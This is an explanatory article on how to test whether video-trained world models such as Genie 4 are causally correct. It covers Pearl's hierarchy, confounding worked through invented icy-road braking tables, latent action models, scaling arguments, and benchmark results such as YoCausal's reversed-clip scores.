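# Testing whether video-trained world models get cause and effect right

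## What video-trained world models do, and what it means for one to be causally correct

A world model is a machine-learning model that predicts how an environment changes over time, usually in response to actions. Video-trained world models learn to do this from recorded footage. Given a starting image or a description, they generate video of what might happen next, and in interactive versions a user or a software agent can steer the video as it unfolds. Some people want these models for games and film. Others want to use them as simulators, so that a robot arm or a self-driving car could practise in generated scenes, where a crash does no real damage, and engineers could test it there before using it in the real world.

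A simulator has to show what an action would cause. A model is causally correct if, when someone changes a cause, the generated outcome changes as it would in the real world (or in whatever reference world the model imitates) and everything the cause doesn't affect stays the same. Plausibility is a property of a single video, which only has to look like something that could happen, so a model can generate very plausible videos and still be badly wrong about cause and effect.

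### From footage to the next frame

A video frame of 1280 by 720 pixels with three colour values per pixel contains about 2.8 million numbers, and one second of video at 24 frames per second contains about 66 million. A typical model therefore starts with an encoder, a network that compresses frames into a much shorter code. Researchers call the units of this code tokens when they come from a fixed list, and latents when they are continuous numbers. A second network, usually a transformer (the design that also underlies language models), predicts the code of the next frame or the next few frames. A decoder turns that code back into pixels. *Game Worlds on Tap*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Google DeepMind's Genie 2 as having an encoder, a transformer and a decoder. Genie 2 is also a diffusion model, so it starts each prediction from random noise and removes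 the noise in steps. DeepMind did not reveal further details of how it built the system.

The model then adds the new frame to the history and predicts the next one from all the frames so far. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes this step as a conditional probability, which in plain notation is p(next frame | all past frames, action). The model draws one frame from this distribution, and the draw depends on a seed, the number that fixes the model's random choices. A rollout is one continuation generated this way from a given start. Two rollouts from the same frame with the same actions can differ because their seeds differ.

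Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) note in *Genie 3* that generating an environment frame by frame is harder than generating a whole video at once, because inaccuracies accumulate as the model feeds its output back in. They add that when a user returns to a place after a minute, the model has to draw on what it generated a minute earlier. At Genie 3's 24 frames per second, that is 1,440 frames back, and the computation has to run several times a second as new inputs arrive.

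Training adjusts the networks until their predictions match what the recordings showed next. No one acts in the world or tries anything out during training, which Wang and colleagues describe as open-loop learning from passive observation of large amounts of data. They also point out that large video models use past frames to represent the state of the world. The model has no variable that must hold a car's speed, so it has to extract the speed from the car's position in successive frames, and it can't extract information the frames don't contain.

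### Text prompts and control signals

A text-conditioned video generator takes a sentence and returns a finished clip. Some generators process all the frames together, so an early frame can depend on a later one. Wang and colleagues consider this a drawback because such a model can no longer reason along the sequence from cause to effect. They also observe that if a prompt mentions a falling apple and the apple in the video falls, it is unclear whether the model captured the physics of the scene or just followed the text.

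An action-conditioned model takes a control signal at each step, such as a key press or a robot command. A key press doesn't describe what should follow, so the model has to predict the outcome. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to play Minecraft inside a learned world model, using mouse and keyboard actions. It then obtained diamonds in the actual game, a task of more than 20,000 actions, without having practised there. This is good evidence that the world model got enough of the game's cause and effect right for the skill to carry over, though it covers only one game with fixed rules.

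Many current systems accept both kinds of input, Genie 4 among them.

### Genie 4

Google DeepMind released Genie 4 as a research preview on 27 October 2026. The launch post, *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026), lists native audio, "advanced physics" and natural human motion among the model's features. A user sets the scene with a text description or an image, moves through it with keyboard and mouse, and can type further prompts while it runs, for example to change the weather or add a character. According to the product page, also titled *Genie 4* (Google DeepMind), the company's video generator, Gemini Omni, grounds the simulations in real-world appearance and behaviour, and other Gemini models supply reasoning that helps keep a scene coherent.

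That reasoning runs during the simulation. Deutscher (2026), in *Google introduces cutting-edge Genie 4 world model*, quotes the developers as saying that Gemini "continuously observes the scene", splits a goal into steps and checks incoming frames to see whether each step succeeded. Tejas Kulkarni, a research director at Google, calls such combinations "hybrid world models" in a briefing quoted by Slashdot's *Google's Genie 4 World Model Adds Audio, More Realistic Worlds* (2026). The Chinese news portal 凤凰网, in *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026), uses a kitchen stove fire to show what the planner is for. Smoke should come next, then the sprinklers, then people reacting, and a purely generative model has trouble keeping such a chain of events consistent for long.

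DeepMind claims that users can create worlds with "plausible cause-and-effect sequences", but a plausible sequence need not be correct. One of the prompts shown under that heading has a robot arm dispense liquid into a lab plate, "triggering tiny electric sparks". Pipetting does not normally cause sparks, and they appear in the video because the prompt asked for them. The video is a good demonstration of directing events, but it doesn't show what the model would have generated if the prompt had stopped at the liquid. The planner also makes results harder to interpret, because a correct sequence may come from Gemini's script, the video model's own dynamics or a mixture of the two. The source may not matter to someone who will only ever use the combined system, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to know whether the result will hold for an action that Gemini did not plan for.

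DeepMind acknowledges that visual details and object permanence (the persistence of things that leave the view) can drift, more noticeably in longer runs, after several complex edits and when the user moves around. The model currently supports "around a minute" of continuous interaction. A press report, *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move like real life* (Gangwar, 2026), gives two minutes, but as the time for which a scene stays consistent. DeepMind's figure is safer for planning a test. DeepMind also lists interactions among several independent agents as an open research problem.

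Drift makes a world model harder to test as well as less enjoyable to use. If a parked van disappears fifty seconds after the user brakes, it is unclear whether the braking caused this or the van would have disappeared anyway.

The proposed uses range from filmmaking and interactive learning to worlds in which software agents learn new skills. In early robotics experiments, another Gemini model writes step-by-step captions for Genie 4 to render. Google DeepMind (2024) proposed training and evaluating agents in generated worlds when it introduced Genie 2, and Waymo has built a variant of Genie 3 to simulate rare driving events for its robotaxis. Plausible cause and effect is enough for filmmaking but not for Waymo's driving simulations.

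### Seeing, doing and imagining otherwise

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, and one street scene can illustrate all three. Cars approach a pedestrian crossing in winter. Some drivers brake hard and others gently, and a camera records whether each car stops in time.

The first level, seeing, is about what usually goes with what. Of the cars that braked hard, how many stopped? The second level, doing, is about interventions. If someone made a car brake hard, regardless of what its driver would have chosen, would it stop? Pearl writes this intervention as do(brake hard). The third level, imagining otherwise, is about how a particular case would have turned out if something had been different. If a car braked hard and slid into the crossing, would that car have stopped if the driver had braked gently?

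Suppose half of the recorded approaches happened on black ice, which the camera does not show. The drivers had heard a radio warning, so most of them braked gently on the ice. The cars have no anti-lock brakes, so hard braking on ice makes them slide. The figures are invented.

| | Hard braking | Gentle braking |
|---|---|---|
| Dry road, 100 approaches | 90 cars, 90 stop | 10 cars, 9 stop |
| Icy road, 100 approaches | 10 cars, 2 stop | 90 cars, 54 stop |
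| What the footage shows overall | 92 of 100 stop | 63 of 100 stop |
| If all 200 cars braked this way | 120 of 200 stop (60%) | 150 of 200 stop (75%) |

In the footage, cars that brake hard stop far more often than those that don't, but making a car brake hard lowers its chance of stopping. The third row of figures is p(next | state, action), where the state is what the camera shows. The fourth is p(next | state, do(action)). They differ because the ice is a confounder, meaning that it affects both what drivers do and whether cars stop. If the camera had shown the ice, it would have been part of the state, and the two quantities would have been equal for each kind of road.

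A video-trained model learns the first quantity. A user who presses the brake key asks for the second, because no radio warning caused the key press. The model will often still predict correctly, because in many scenes the frames show everything relevant. But the training objective does not distinguish those scenes from ones where the frames leave out something relevant.

The third level, which is more demanding still, covers questions such as what would have happened to the car that slid if it had braked gently. To answer that, we infer the hidden facts from what did happen, change only the braking, and run the scene forward with those facts held fixed. In the table every car that braked hard and slid was on ice, so the road was icy. On ice, 80 cars in 100 would slide under hard braking and 60 in 100 would stop under gentle braking. Between 40 and 60 cars must belong to both groups, so the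 chance that gentle braking would have saved this car is between 40/80 and 60/80, or 50 to 75 per cent. Even a perfect experiment on all the cars would not narrow that range without a further assumption about how individual cars differ.

Developers commonly use "counterfactual" more loosely than Pearl does. Ball and Spencer (2025) write in *Genie 3* that typed-in events allow users to "model counterfactuals", and Parker-Holder and Fruchter also describe counterfactual, or "what if", scenarios. Most of these are interventions in Pearl's sense, because the user adds a storm to a running scene and watches what happens. A counterfactual would mean going back and replaying the same situation with the storm added and everything else kept the same. Reusing the seed comes close, but nobody has guaranteed that the same random numbers represent the same hidden facts once the input has changed. The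 looser usage does little harm as long as buyers don't take it as a promise about Pearl's third level.

### Three requirements

For testing purposes, causal correctness comes down to three requirements:

1. The outcome responds to the cause. Changing the action changes the result in the direction, by the amount and at the time that the reference world would show.
2. Everything unaffected stays the same.
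3. The effect goes to the right action. What the brake did follows from the brake, and it happens to the car whose brake it was.

A world model generates a video of a street with a red light ahead. The user controls a blue car, a white car drives in the next lane, and a van stands at the kerb. The user presses the brake key. The blue car slows, its nose dips, its brake lights glow, and it stops at the line with the white car beside it. The reflections and sound are right, and a viewer looking for mistakes in the video would find none.

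If we run the model again from the same frame with the same seed, but without pressing the brake, the blue car still slows and halts at the line exactly as before. Cars stop at red lights in the model's training footage, so it generates a stop whatever the user does, and the first requirement fails. The second fails because the van is missing from the new video, and a brake pedal can't remove a van. The white car, which stopped in the first video, now drives through the light, so the brake key does have an effect, but on the wrong car. Each video could pass for a recording, because cars do stop for reasons the viewer doesn't know, kerbs are often empty, and some drivers run red lights.

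A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. If this model were used as a simulator to train a driving policy, the agent would learn that it doesn't need to brake at red lights.

The second requirement takes some judgement to apply. If the blue car does not brake, a car behind it may not have to brake either, and that difference is a proper effect of the change. The change can affect more of the scene as the rollout goes on, so it is easiest to tell what should stay the same in the first seconds, when drift has also had the least time to build up. All three requirements also need a reference to compare the rollout with. Minecraft and real streets provide one, but the dragon race in DeepMind's sample prompts does not, because no fact determines how much a dragon should slow when its rider tightens the reins.

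### The contrast with a physics engine

A physics engine, the kind of program behind conventional games and robot simulators, meets these requirements largely because of how it is built. It stores each object's position, velocity, mass and friction. At every step it applies rules that compute the next values from the current ones and the control input, and then it draws the picture from the result. For example, the rule for a car braking with locked wheels on a level road gives a stopping distance of v²/(2μg), where v is the speed, μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road, and g is the acceleration of gravity. At 50 km/h, the car stops in about 14 metres on dry asphalt (μ = 0.7) and about 98 metres on ice (μ = 0.1).

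An intervention in such a program means overwriting one value. Setting the blue car's brake to zero stops its speed from falling. The van stays because no rule changed its record, and the white car's brake setting remains the same. The effect of the ice is also explicit, because the engine can't compute anything without a value for friction.

The engine can still be wrong about the real world if its friction values are off or its rules leave something out. It also covers only scenes whose state and equations someone has specified by hand, an approach Wang and colleagues describe as precise and interpretable but hard to scale. DeepMind's sample prompts for Genie 4 include a crowded railway platform and a river of satin blowing across a meadow, and writing the equations for either would be laborious. Parker-Holder and Fruchter say Genie 3's worlds are more dynamic than those of methods that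 need an explicit 3D representation, because the model creates them frame by frame, and that their consistency emerged without anyone building it in.

A trained network may well encode speed or friction in its activations and use them much as an engine would. But its design does not require this, and it has no labelled value to overwrite. Anyone who wants to change one cause in a video model has to do it through the model's inputs: a starting frame, a prompt or a key press.

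## Checking which causal questions the training footage can answer

When a user presses a brake key, the model's response is based on clips in which somebody else decided when to brake. So an evaluation should start by finding out how the people, robots or programs in the training data chose their actions, and whether they knew something the camera didn't show. This can reveal, before anyone generates a test video, that the footage can't answer some causal questions.

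### A perfect predictor that ranks the actions wrongly

The pedestrian crossing example showed that what follows an action in footage can differ from what happens when someone intervenes to make that action occur. A second invented example, about skidding, shows how badly this difference can mislead a model that predicts its footage perfectly. Suppose a company has 1,000 clips of cars braking, half of them on roads with ice that the camera can't pick up. The drivers know about the ice, so they brake gently in 90% of the icy clips and hard in 90% of the dry ones.

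| | Gentle braking | Hard braking |
|---|---|---|
| Icy road, 500 clips | 450 clips, 20% skid: 90 skids | 50 clips, 60% skid: 30 skids |
| Dry road, 500 clips | 50 clips, 1% skid: 0.5 skids | 450 clips, 5% skid: 22.5 skids |
| What the footage shows overall | 90.5 of 500 skid (18.1%) | 52.5 of 500 skid (10.5%) |
| If all 1,000 cars braked this way | 105 of 1,000 skid (10.5%) | 325 of 1,000 skid (32.5%) |

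The half skids are averages, and it is a coincidence that 10.5% appears twice. Hard braking is worse on ice and also worse on a dry road, yet in the footage as a whole it looks safer. Written out, the two calculations differ only in how they weight the two surfaces:

p(skid | action) = p(skid | action, ice) × p(ice | action) + p(skid | action, dry) × p(dry | action)

p(skid | do(action)) = p(skid | action, ice) × p(ice) + p(skid | action, dry) × p(dry)

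In the footage, nine in ten gentle stops happened on ice, which gives 0.20 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.181. If every driver were made to brake gently, only half the stops would be on ice, which would give 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.105.

A model that has learned this footage perfectly will generate a skid in 18.1% of its gentle stops and in 10.5% of its hard ones. An agent that plans with the model will therefore brake hard, and on real roads it will skid 32.5% of the time, about three times as often as if it had braked gently. Testing the model on held-out clips would not expose the problem, because the drivers in those clips also knew about the ice.

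More footage of the same kind doesn't help either. A million such clips would only give more precise estimates of the 18.1% and the 10.5%, and a larger network would only fit those figures more closely.

Making the ice visible helps, as it would have at the crossing, because the model can then learn separate skid rates for icy and dry roads. It still needs examples of both actions on both surfaces. Here it would have 50 clips of hard braking on ice, but it would have had none if the drivers had been a little more careful.

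Randomising the actions also removes the problem, even if the camera can't see the ice. If a coin toss decides how each car brakes, half of the gentle stops and half of the hard stops happen on ice, and the footage gives 10.5% and 32.5% directly.

Recording the actions isn't enough, since the table fully records the drivers' braking and still ranks gentle and hard stops wrongly. Recorded actions are much more useful when they come from people or programs with different habits. Suppose the company adds 1,000 clips from visitors who never heard about the ice and who brake hard half the time on either surface. In the combined footage, 14.3% of gentle stops and 21.5% of hard stops end in a skid. The ranking is now right, although both figures are still inaccurate. If the company also labels each clip by kind of driver, it can get the right figures from the visitors' clips alone.

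Anyone assessing a real model can ask its developer who or what chose the actions in the footage, what they knew, and how often they did something unusual in an ordinary situation. Footage of skilled people doing their jobs is usually the easiest to collect, but it tends to contain very few unusual actions.

### What the causal hierarchy theorem does and doesn't rule out

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved a general result about cases like the icy road, called the causal hierarchy theorem, in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. They describe a world by a structural causal model, which consists of a list of variables, a rule for computing each variable from some of the others and from unobserved background factors, and a probability for each setting of those factors. A complete model determines the answer to every question at all three of Pearl's levels.

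The theorem concerns someone who knows every probability at one level exactly, as if from unlimited data, but doesn't have the model and assumes nothing about the rules. For almost every world, there is some question at a higher level that this person can't answer. "Almost every" means that if we drew a world at random from any smooth distribution, the chance of drawing an exception would be zero. Between seeing and doing there are no exceptions. For every world, there is another that produces exactly the same observations but in which some action has a different effect.

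One of their examples involves a treatment. Half of the patients get it, half of the patients recover, and the data show no relation between the two. That fits a useless treatment. It also fits a world with four equally common kinds of patient:

- Some recover whatever happens, and get the treatment.
- Some recover whatever happens, and don't get it.
- Some die whatever happens, and get it.
- Some would recover only with the treatment, and don't get it.

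The data from this world are identical, but treating everyone would raise recovery from 50% to 75%. The icy footage also fits a town with no ice, where gentle braking causes skids 18.1% of the time and hard braking 10.5%. A model that predicts the clips perfectly does equally well in both towns, but the right advice to a driver in one is the opposite of the right advice in the other.

The theorem shows that passive data leave some causal questions open, but the data may still settle others. People sometimes overstate this result by citing it as proof that models trained on passive video can't learn cause and effect. The theorem also applies only to someone who makes no assumptions, and Bareinboim and colleagues write that it is not a general impossibility result. Much of the research in their field works out which modest assumptions are enough to infer effects from observations. *A Topological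 Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) likewise concludes that observations never fully determine the effects of interventions without assumptions, but that strong enough assumptions make the problem solvable.

The most important assumption for video is that the frames show everything that influenced both the action and the outcome. This is often close to true for a recorded computer game, because the recording shows the same screen the player saw. It is much harder to defend for dashcam footage, because the driver may have reacted to things the camera missed, such as the steering going light or a weather forecast. The frames' time order rules out the future causing the past, but a hidden common cause can still produce both a driver's braking and the skid that follows.

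A network trained to predict footage may not learn the causal structure behind it, even if it predicts well. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs systems of size n in which a fixed-length description is enough to answer the observational questions, but recording the answers to the interventional questions takes a number of bits that grows with n². A network could therefore learn to predict such a system without storing most of what it would need to work out the effects of an intervention. These are worst-case constructions, and nobody has shown that streets or kitchens resemble them.

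### Actions that the model takes for evidence

A gentle stop in the footage is good evidence of ice, so a model that has learned the footage well should also treat a user's gentle press of the brake key as evidence of ice. With the weights in the icy calculation, one gentle press raises the probability of ice from 50% to 90%, and two in a row raise it to almost 99% if the recorded drivers made each choice separately. Other cars in the rollout may then begin to slide and pedestrians may shuffle, so the user's gentle braking appears to have caused the ice.

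In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call it a delusion when a sequence model treats its own actions as evidence about the world. In their example, one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. A model is trained on recordings of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The opened box always contains the prize in these recordings, so the model assigns this a probability of 1. When the model then has to choose without information about where the prize is, it picks a box at random, treats its own choice as proof that the prize is there, and predicts success with certainty, although the correct probability is one half.

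Their remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. The formula for updating beliefs about the hidden fact then drops the factor for how likely the expert would have been to act that way, and keeps the factor for what happened afterwards. On the icy road, a gentle press would leave the probability of ice at 50%. If the car then skidded, the probability would correctly rise to about 95%, because a skid under gentle braking is evidence of ice. Dropping the right factor requires knowing that the ice came before the braking and influenced it, and frames and key presses alone aren't always enough to establish that.

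Ortega and colleagues distinguish their problem from observational confounding. The model of the expert is accurate, but it goes wrong when someone uses it to act. They add that the delusion has little effect if the observations are rich enough to reveal the hidden fact, because the action then adds no further evidence. A video model given ten seconds of cars sliding already has evidence of ice, whereas one given a single image with no sign of ice has only the key press as evidence. Testers should therefore expect more trouble with short starting clips.

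### When the model has to guess the actions

Most video on the internet comes with no record of anyone's actions. Developers who want to use it anyway often train a latent action model, as Google DeepMind did for the first Genie in 2024. One network, the inverse model, looks at two frames and compresses the difference between them into a short code z. Another, the forward model, takes the earlier frame and z and tries to reproduce the later frame:

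z = inverse(frame now, next frame), predicted next frame = forward(frame now, z)

Training minimizes the prediction error. Because z is short, developers hope it will hold only what the forward model couldn't predict without it, namely what the agent did. They then train a world model on these codes and use a small amount of labelled data to translate real controls into them.

This recipe doesn't specify an agent, though, so the code will hold whatever helps predict the next frame, and a passing bus may help more than a moving hand. In *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025) analyzed a simplified version in which every network is linear and each new frame is the sum of the old frame, the agent's effect and all other changes. They proved that when the agent's effect and the other changes are unrelated to what the current frame shows, training amounts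 to principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which data vary most. The code therefore captures the largest changes, whatever caused them. In their simulations, it captured the agent's effect first when other agents' effects were half as strong, and the other agents' effects first when those were twice as strong.

They also found that the code held less information about the action when the agent was more predictable. If a driver always brakes at the same spot, the forward model can predict the braking from the frame without z. Expert footage is therefore a poor source of latent actions for much the same reason it was a poor source of skid rates.

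Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, proved that in the linear setting the best possible code always carries some irrelevant content from the next frame, as long as that content varies. They then looked for the same leak in LAPA, a nonlinear latent action model, using pairs of video clips in which different-looking robots made the same movement. They computed the code from the current frame of one clip and the next frame of the other. If the code had held only the movement, the forward model would have drawn the first clip's robot, slightly further along. Instead, it drew something that looked more like the other robot. On a standard measure of pixel accuracy, the picture scored 7.3 decibels below the normal result when compared with the correct next frame, but only 1.9 below when compared with the other clip's next frame.

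Several groups have measured how much of the code comes from the background. In *Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) placed simulated walking and hopping bodies in front of moving video, froze either the body or the background, and recorded how much the code changed. The background accounted for 76% of the combined response in LAPO, an early method that predicts pixels, 40% in LAOM, which predicts learned features, and 9% in their own method. Their method trains a compact description of each frame to distinguish it from neighbouring frames, so anything that looks the same in all of them doesn't help.

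Methods that use recorded actions still tend to outperform those that don't. Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), who built LAOM, found in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* that using action labels for 2.5% of the data while learning the code improved performance on the control tasks by a factor of 4.2 on average. That was still a little under half of what an imitator with all the labels achieved. In Xie and colleagues' comparison, LAOM with 128,000 labels recovered the true actions more accurately than their unlabelled method on three of four tasks and tied on the other. The background still made up 25% of LAOM's response, so a code can contain a lot of irrelevant information and still contain the action.

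Spurious signals in the inferred actions do reach the generated video. In *Causally Debiased Latent Action Model for Embodied Action-Conditioned World Models*, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined DreamDojo, a robot world model pretrained on videos of people. Its inverse model, which infers actions from pairs of frames, responded substantially to two identical frames and to small artificial camera shifts. Even after training on real robot commands, the world model kept moving the robot when the command was zero. Tracked points ended up 10.7 pixels from where they would be in a still image in the version with 2 billion parameters, and 9.4 pixels in the version with 14 billion.

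Wei and colleagues then retrained the code to give more weight to the body and the objects it handles, to represent similar actions alike across different scenes, and to stay close to zero when frames are identical. The leftover motion fell to 5.0 and 2.2 pixels. Removing the training component that calibrates the code made its response to camera shifts about five times larger, but the generated motion became slightly more accurate in that comparison. One therefore has to check the videos separately, even when the code is cleaner.

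In uncontrolled footage, it may be unclear whose action the code should represent. Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, trained on a very large collection of YouTube videos and found that the code captured events such as a person walking into the room, which they could then transfer to another video. The codes mostly described changes at a location in the image, relative to the camera, rather than the movements of a particular body. Still, after they trained a small controller to translate known actions into these codes, the model planned manipulation and navigation about as well as models trained with action labels from the start.

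### Learning the rule or the nearest example

All of these failures involve hidden causes or missing labels. An older experiment avoided both problems. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video generators on videos of simulated balls that rolled at constant speed, collided or fell along a curve. Everything relevant was visible, the laws were simple and exact, and the researchers could check the speeds measured in a generated video against the correct ones.

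The study used three kinds of test. When speeds and sizes were within the range seen in training, the errors were tiny and shrank with more data and larger models. When they were outside that range, the errors were around ten times larger, and neither more data nor a larger model fixed them. The third, combinational test put familiar objects in new arrangements, and the results improved with more varied training data. Human raters found 67% of the videos abnormal when training had covered 6 types of arrangement, and 10% when it had covered 60.

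The models seemed to copy the nearest training example instead of applying a law. When a test paired a colour and shape that never appeared together in training, a model would keep the colour and change the object into a shape that had appeared in that colour. Kang and colleagues found that colour mattered most in choosing the example to copy, followed by size, speed and then shape. In a braking test, a visible patch of ice therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will predict braking on ice correctly. If the training footage hardly ever shows hard braking on ice, the model may copy hard braking from a scene that looks similar.

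This work is dated in one respect, because the models were small by current standards and were trained only on coloured shapes. Later systems trained on broad video do better on unfamiliar tasks. *Video Models Are Zero-Shot Learners and Reasoners* (Wiedemer et al., 2025) reported that Google's Veo 3 could solve small mazes and many other visual problems it had not been specifically trained to solve. The earlier result on variety has held up, so it is more useful to ask what range of situations the footage covers than how many hours of it there are.

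### Whether scale will solve it

Researchers disagree about how far more and better video can overcome these problems. Brooks, Peebles and colleagues (2024) argued in *Video Generation Models as World Simulators*, OpenAI's report on its video generator Sora, that scaling up such models was a promising path towards general simulators of the physical world. Objects in Sora's videos kept their shape as the camera moved and often persisted while out of view, although nobody had built in rules for this. The researchers also acknowledged that Sora got basic interactions such as breaking glass wrong.

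Those on this side have a good answer to the icy road example. Ice usually leaves some visible sign. A long enough clip may show the drivers' breath, a gritting lorry or another car skidding, and a large enough model can learn to use such hints. Ortega and colleagues' exception then applies, and the key press is no longer evidence about whether the road is icy. Interactive data help further, because players and robots try things that careful drivers don't. The best example so far is the world model behind Dreamer 4, the Minecraft agent whose skills carried over to the real game. It learned to respond to controls from a small amount of footage with recorded actions and learned most of the rest from unlabelled video.

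DeepMind researchers Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that any agent that does nearly as well as possible under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. The better the agent does, the more accurate the model. The idea of the proof is that one could change the environment in many ways and work out its causal structure just from how the agent's decisions change.

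The theorem assumes that the agent learns which change has occurred and that the best decision depends on the changes. The main proof also covers only tasks in which the decision doesn't influence the variables that determine the payoff, such as classifying an image. Braking a car is not naturally one of these tasks. More importantly, the theorem starts from an agent that is already robust. It doesn't show that training on footage produces one, and the agent that planned on the icy clips would fail as soon as its own braking replaced the drivers'. The result is consistent with the hierarchy theorem, because doing well under interventions already requires knowledge about interventions. It is also a good reason to test for robustness under deliberate changes.

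There is weaker evidence that size alone makes a model follow actions more accurately. When Wei and colleagues compared the two sizes of DreamDojo, the larger one followed latent actions less accurately, with an average error of 40.3 pixels against 34.0. With robot commands, the larger model had a lower average error (11.1 pixels against 12.6) but a higher median error (9.0 against 8.2). This comparison covers one family of models with one flawed action code, so it provides little evidence about scaling in general. The results are consistent with the argument in Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Autonomous Video Generation for Self-Evolving World Models*, that predicting what tends to happen in observed data is a different task from estimating what a particular action by a particular body will do.

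Yann LeCun, one of Garrido's co-authors, has argued for years that predicting pixels is the wrong target. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed predicting an abstract description of the next moment, so that a model need not use its capacity to predict how every leaf will move. Such systems are called joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). The latent-action results give his view some support. The background took up a far smaller share of the code in the method that predicted features than in the one that predicted pixels, and Lee and colleagues' models attended more to the objects being handled when the models worked on features.

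Models that predict abstract descriptions can still mix up causes. *Disentangling Visual Dynamics for World Model Planning* (2026) compared how strongly two such models reacted to changes unrelated to the agent with how strongly they reacted to the agent's own motion. The ratio of the first to the second was between 0.38 and 0.49 in a grid world and a driving simulator, and below 0.1 in another driving simulator. In the icy road example, a model trained on the same clips to predict "the car skids" as an abstract fact will still give gentle braking the same 18.1% chance of a skid.

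Others want an explicit state, a compact set of variables that the model updates at every step. Wang and colleagues argue that this lets a model separate how the world changes by itself from how the control input changes it, and that video models which keep only a history of frames don't clearly do this. If friction were one of the variables, a tester could at least overwrite it, and the model could leave it unchanged when the user brakes. But the model would still need evidence to set its value. Given the company's 1,000 clips and no visible sign of ice, an explicit-state model could at best assign 50% each to ice and no ice. To get the skid rate right in each case, it would need to know from another source that the drivers had been warned.

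## What can be learned without intervening: realism scores, likelihoods and internal states

Even if the training footage contains enough information to answer a causal question, the model may not have learned the answer. The easiest ways to check don't involve changing a cause and observing the effect. A tester can score the model's generated videos for realism, measure how much probability it assigns to real clips, or look for physical quantities in its activations, the numbers its network computes while producing each frame. Each of these checks can expose a bad model before anyone runs more careful tests, but none can show that pressing a brake key will have the right effect.

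### Scoring finished videos

Physics-IQ, a benchmark by Motamed, Culp and colleagues, consists of 396 laboratory recordings of events such as collisions and flowing liquids. The model receives the start of a recording and generates the next five seconds, and a program compares where, when and how much things move in the generated and filmed versions. Even a carefully repeated event never unfolds in quite the same way, so the researchers filmed every event twice. A model gets a perfect score if its version differs from the filmed one no more than the two takes differ from each other.

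This is stricter than asking whether a video looks right, since a model loses points if a ball bounces convincingly but in the wrong direction. But each recording shows only one thing happening to one scene, so a model can do well by matching the scene to similar footage and reproducing how such scenes usually end.

Other benchmarks have no real footage to compare with and rely on people's judgements of single videos. WorldModelBench contains 67,000 human labels on videos from 14 models, covering whether each video follows its instruction and whether it obeys physics. For example, an object that irregularly grows or shrinks violates conservation of mass. The benchmark also includes a trained judge model with 2 billion parameters, which predicted violations with 9.9% lower error than OpenAI's GPT-4o. Automated judges need to be checked for reliability too. In VideoPhy-2, people rate how well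 a video matches its prompt and whether it obeys physical common sense.

Such scores require only videos, so outsiders can compute them even for a closed system like Genie 4. They are good at catching gross failures, and a robotics company can reasonably reject a model whose cups merge with the table. But they would miss the failure at the red light. Each video is scored separately, so the videos with and without the brake pressed would both get high scores. Scores for following instructions have the further problem that the apple Wang and colleagues described may fall only because the prompt mentioned it.

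### Playing real clips backwards

Researchers can also measure how well real footage, rather than the model's own videos, fits what the model has learned. *YoCausal* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this by reversing clips, an idea from research on infants. Psychologists had found that infants reacted more strongly to a reversed film if the original showed one thing causing another.

Take a three-second clip of someone wiping a dirty plate. In the reversed version, the cloth moves across a clean plate and leaves dirt behind. The tester adds the same random noise to both versions and has the model predict the noise. The squared error of that prediction is the denoising loss:

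loss(clip) = average of (noise added − noise predicted)²

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from videos like those in its training data, so it tends to predict the noise better when a clip resembles them. In theory, the error in this prediction, called the loss, gives an upper bound on the clip's negative log probability under the model, so a higher loss suggests a less likely clip. The bound can be loose, which is one reason to compare two versions of the same clip with the same scenery, lighting and noise. Xie, Li and colleagues averaged the loss over ten noise levels. Their Reverse Surprise Index (RSI) is the share of clips whose reversed version has the higher loss, so guessing gives 50%.

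Many reversed clips are odd for reasons that have little to do with cause and effect. People rarely walk backwards, for instance. The researchers therefore had Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro separate clips in which one event visibly causes another, such as a hammer shattering a vase, from clips without such an event, such as a car cruising along a highway. The Causality Cognition Index (CCI) is the difference between the two groups:

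CCI = RSI(causal clips) − RSI(non-causal clips)

They tested 13 openly available models on 1,232 clips: 500 of everyday scenes, 132 from Physics-IQ, 400 of human actions and 200 of animals. The overall RSI weights the four groups equally. The table shows scores for people and six of the models, with RSI in per cent and CCI in percentage points.

| | Everyday | Physics | Human actions | Animals | Overall RSI | CCI |
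|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.6 | 91.7 | 76.0 | 72.0 | 79.1 | 8.7 |
| LTX-Video-2B | 58.6 | 57.6 | 54.3 | 65.0 | 58.9 | −0.2 |
| LTX-Video-13B | 61.2 | 47.7 | 47.5 | 69.5 | 56.5 | −4.3 |
| Wan2.2-A14B | 36.8 | 77.3 | 66.2 | 36.5 | 54.2 | 5.5 |
| Wan2.1-14B | 37.6 | 70.5 | 66.9 | 38.0 | 53.2 | 5.9 |
| HunyuanVideo | 25.8 | 64.4 | 86.5 | 31.5 | 52.1 | −0.3 |
| AnimateDiff-SDXL | 27.8 | 41.7 | 48.7 | 46.5 | 41.2 | −5.1 |

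People scored far higher overall than any model, even though they marked about a fifth of the clips "unknown", which counted as half right. The two models with the highest RSI had negative CCIs. Xie, Li and colleagues conclude that a model can be sensitive to the direction of time without understanding causality.

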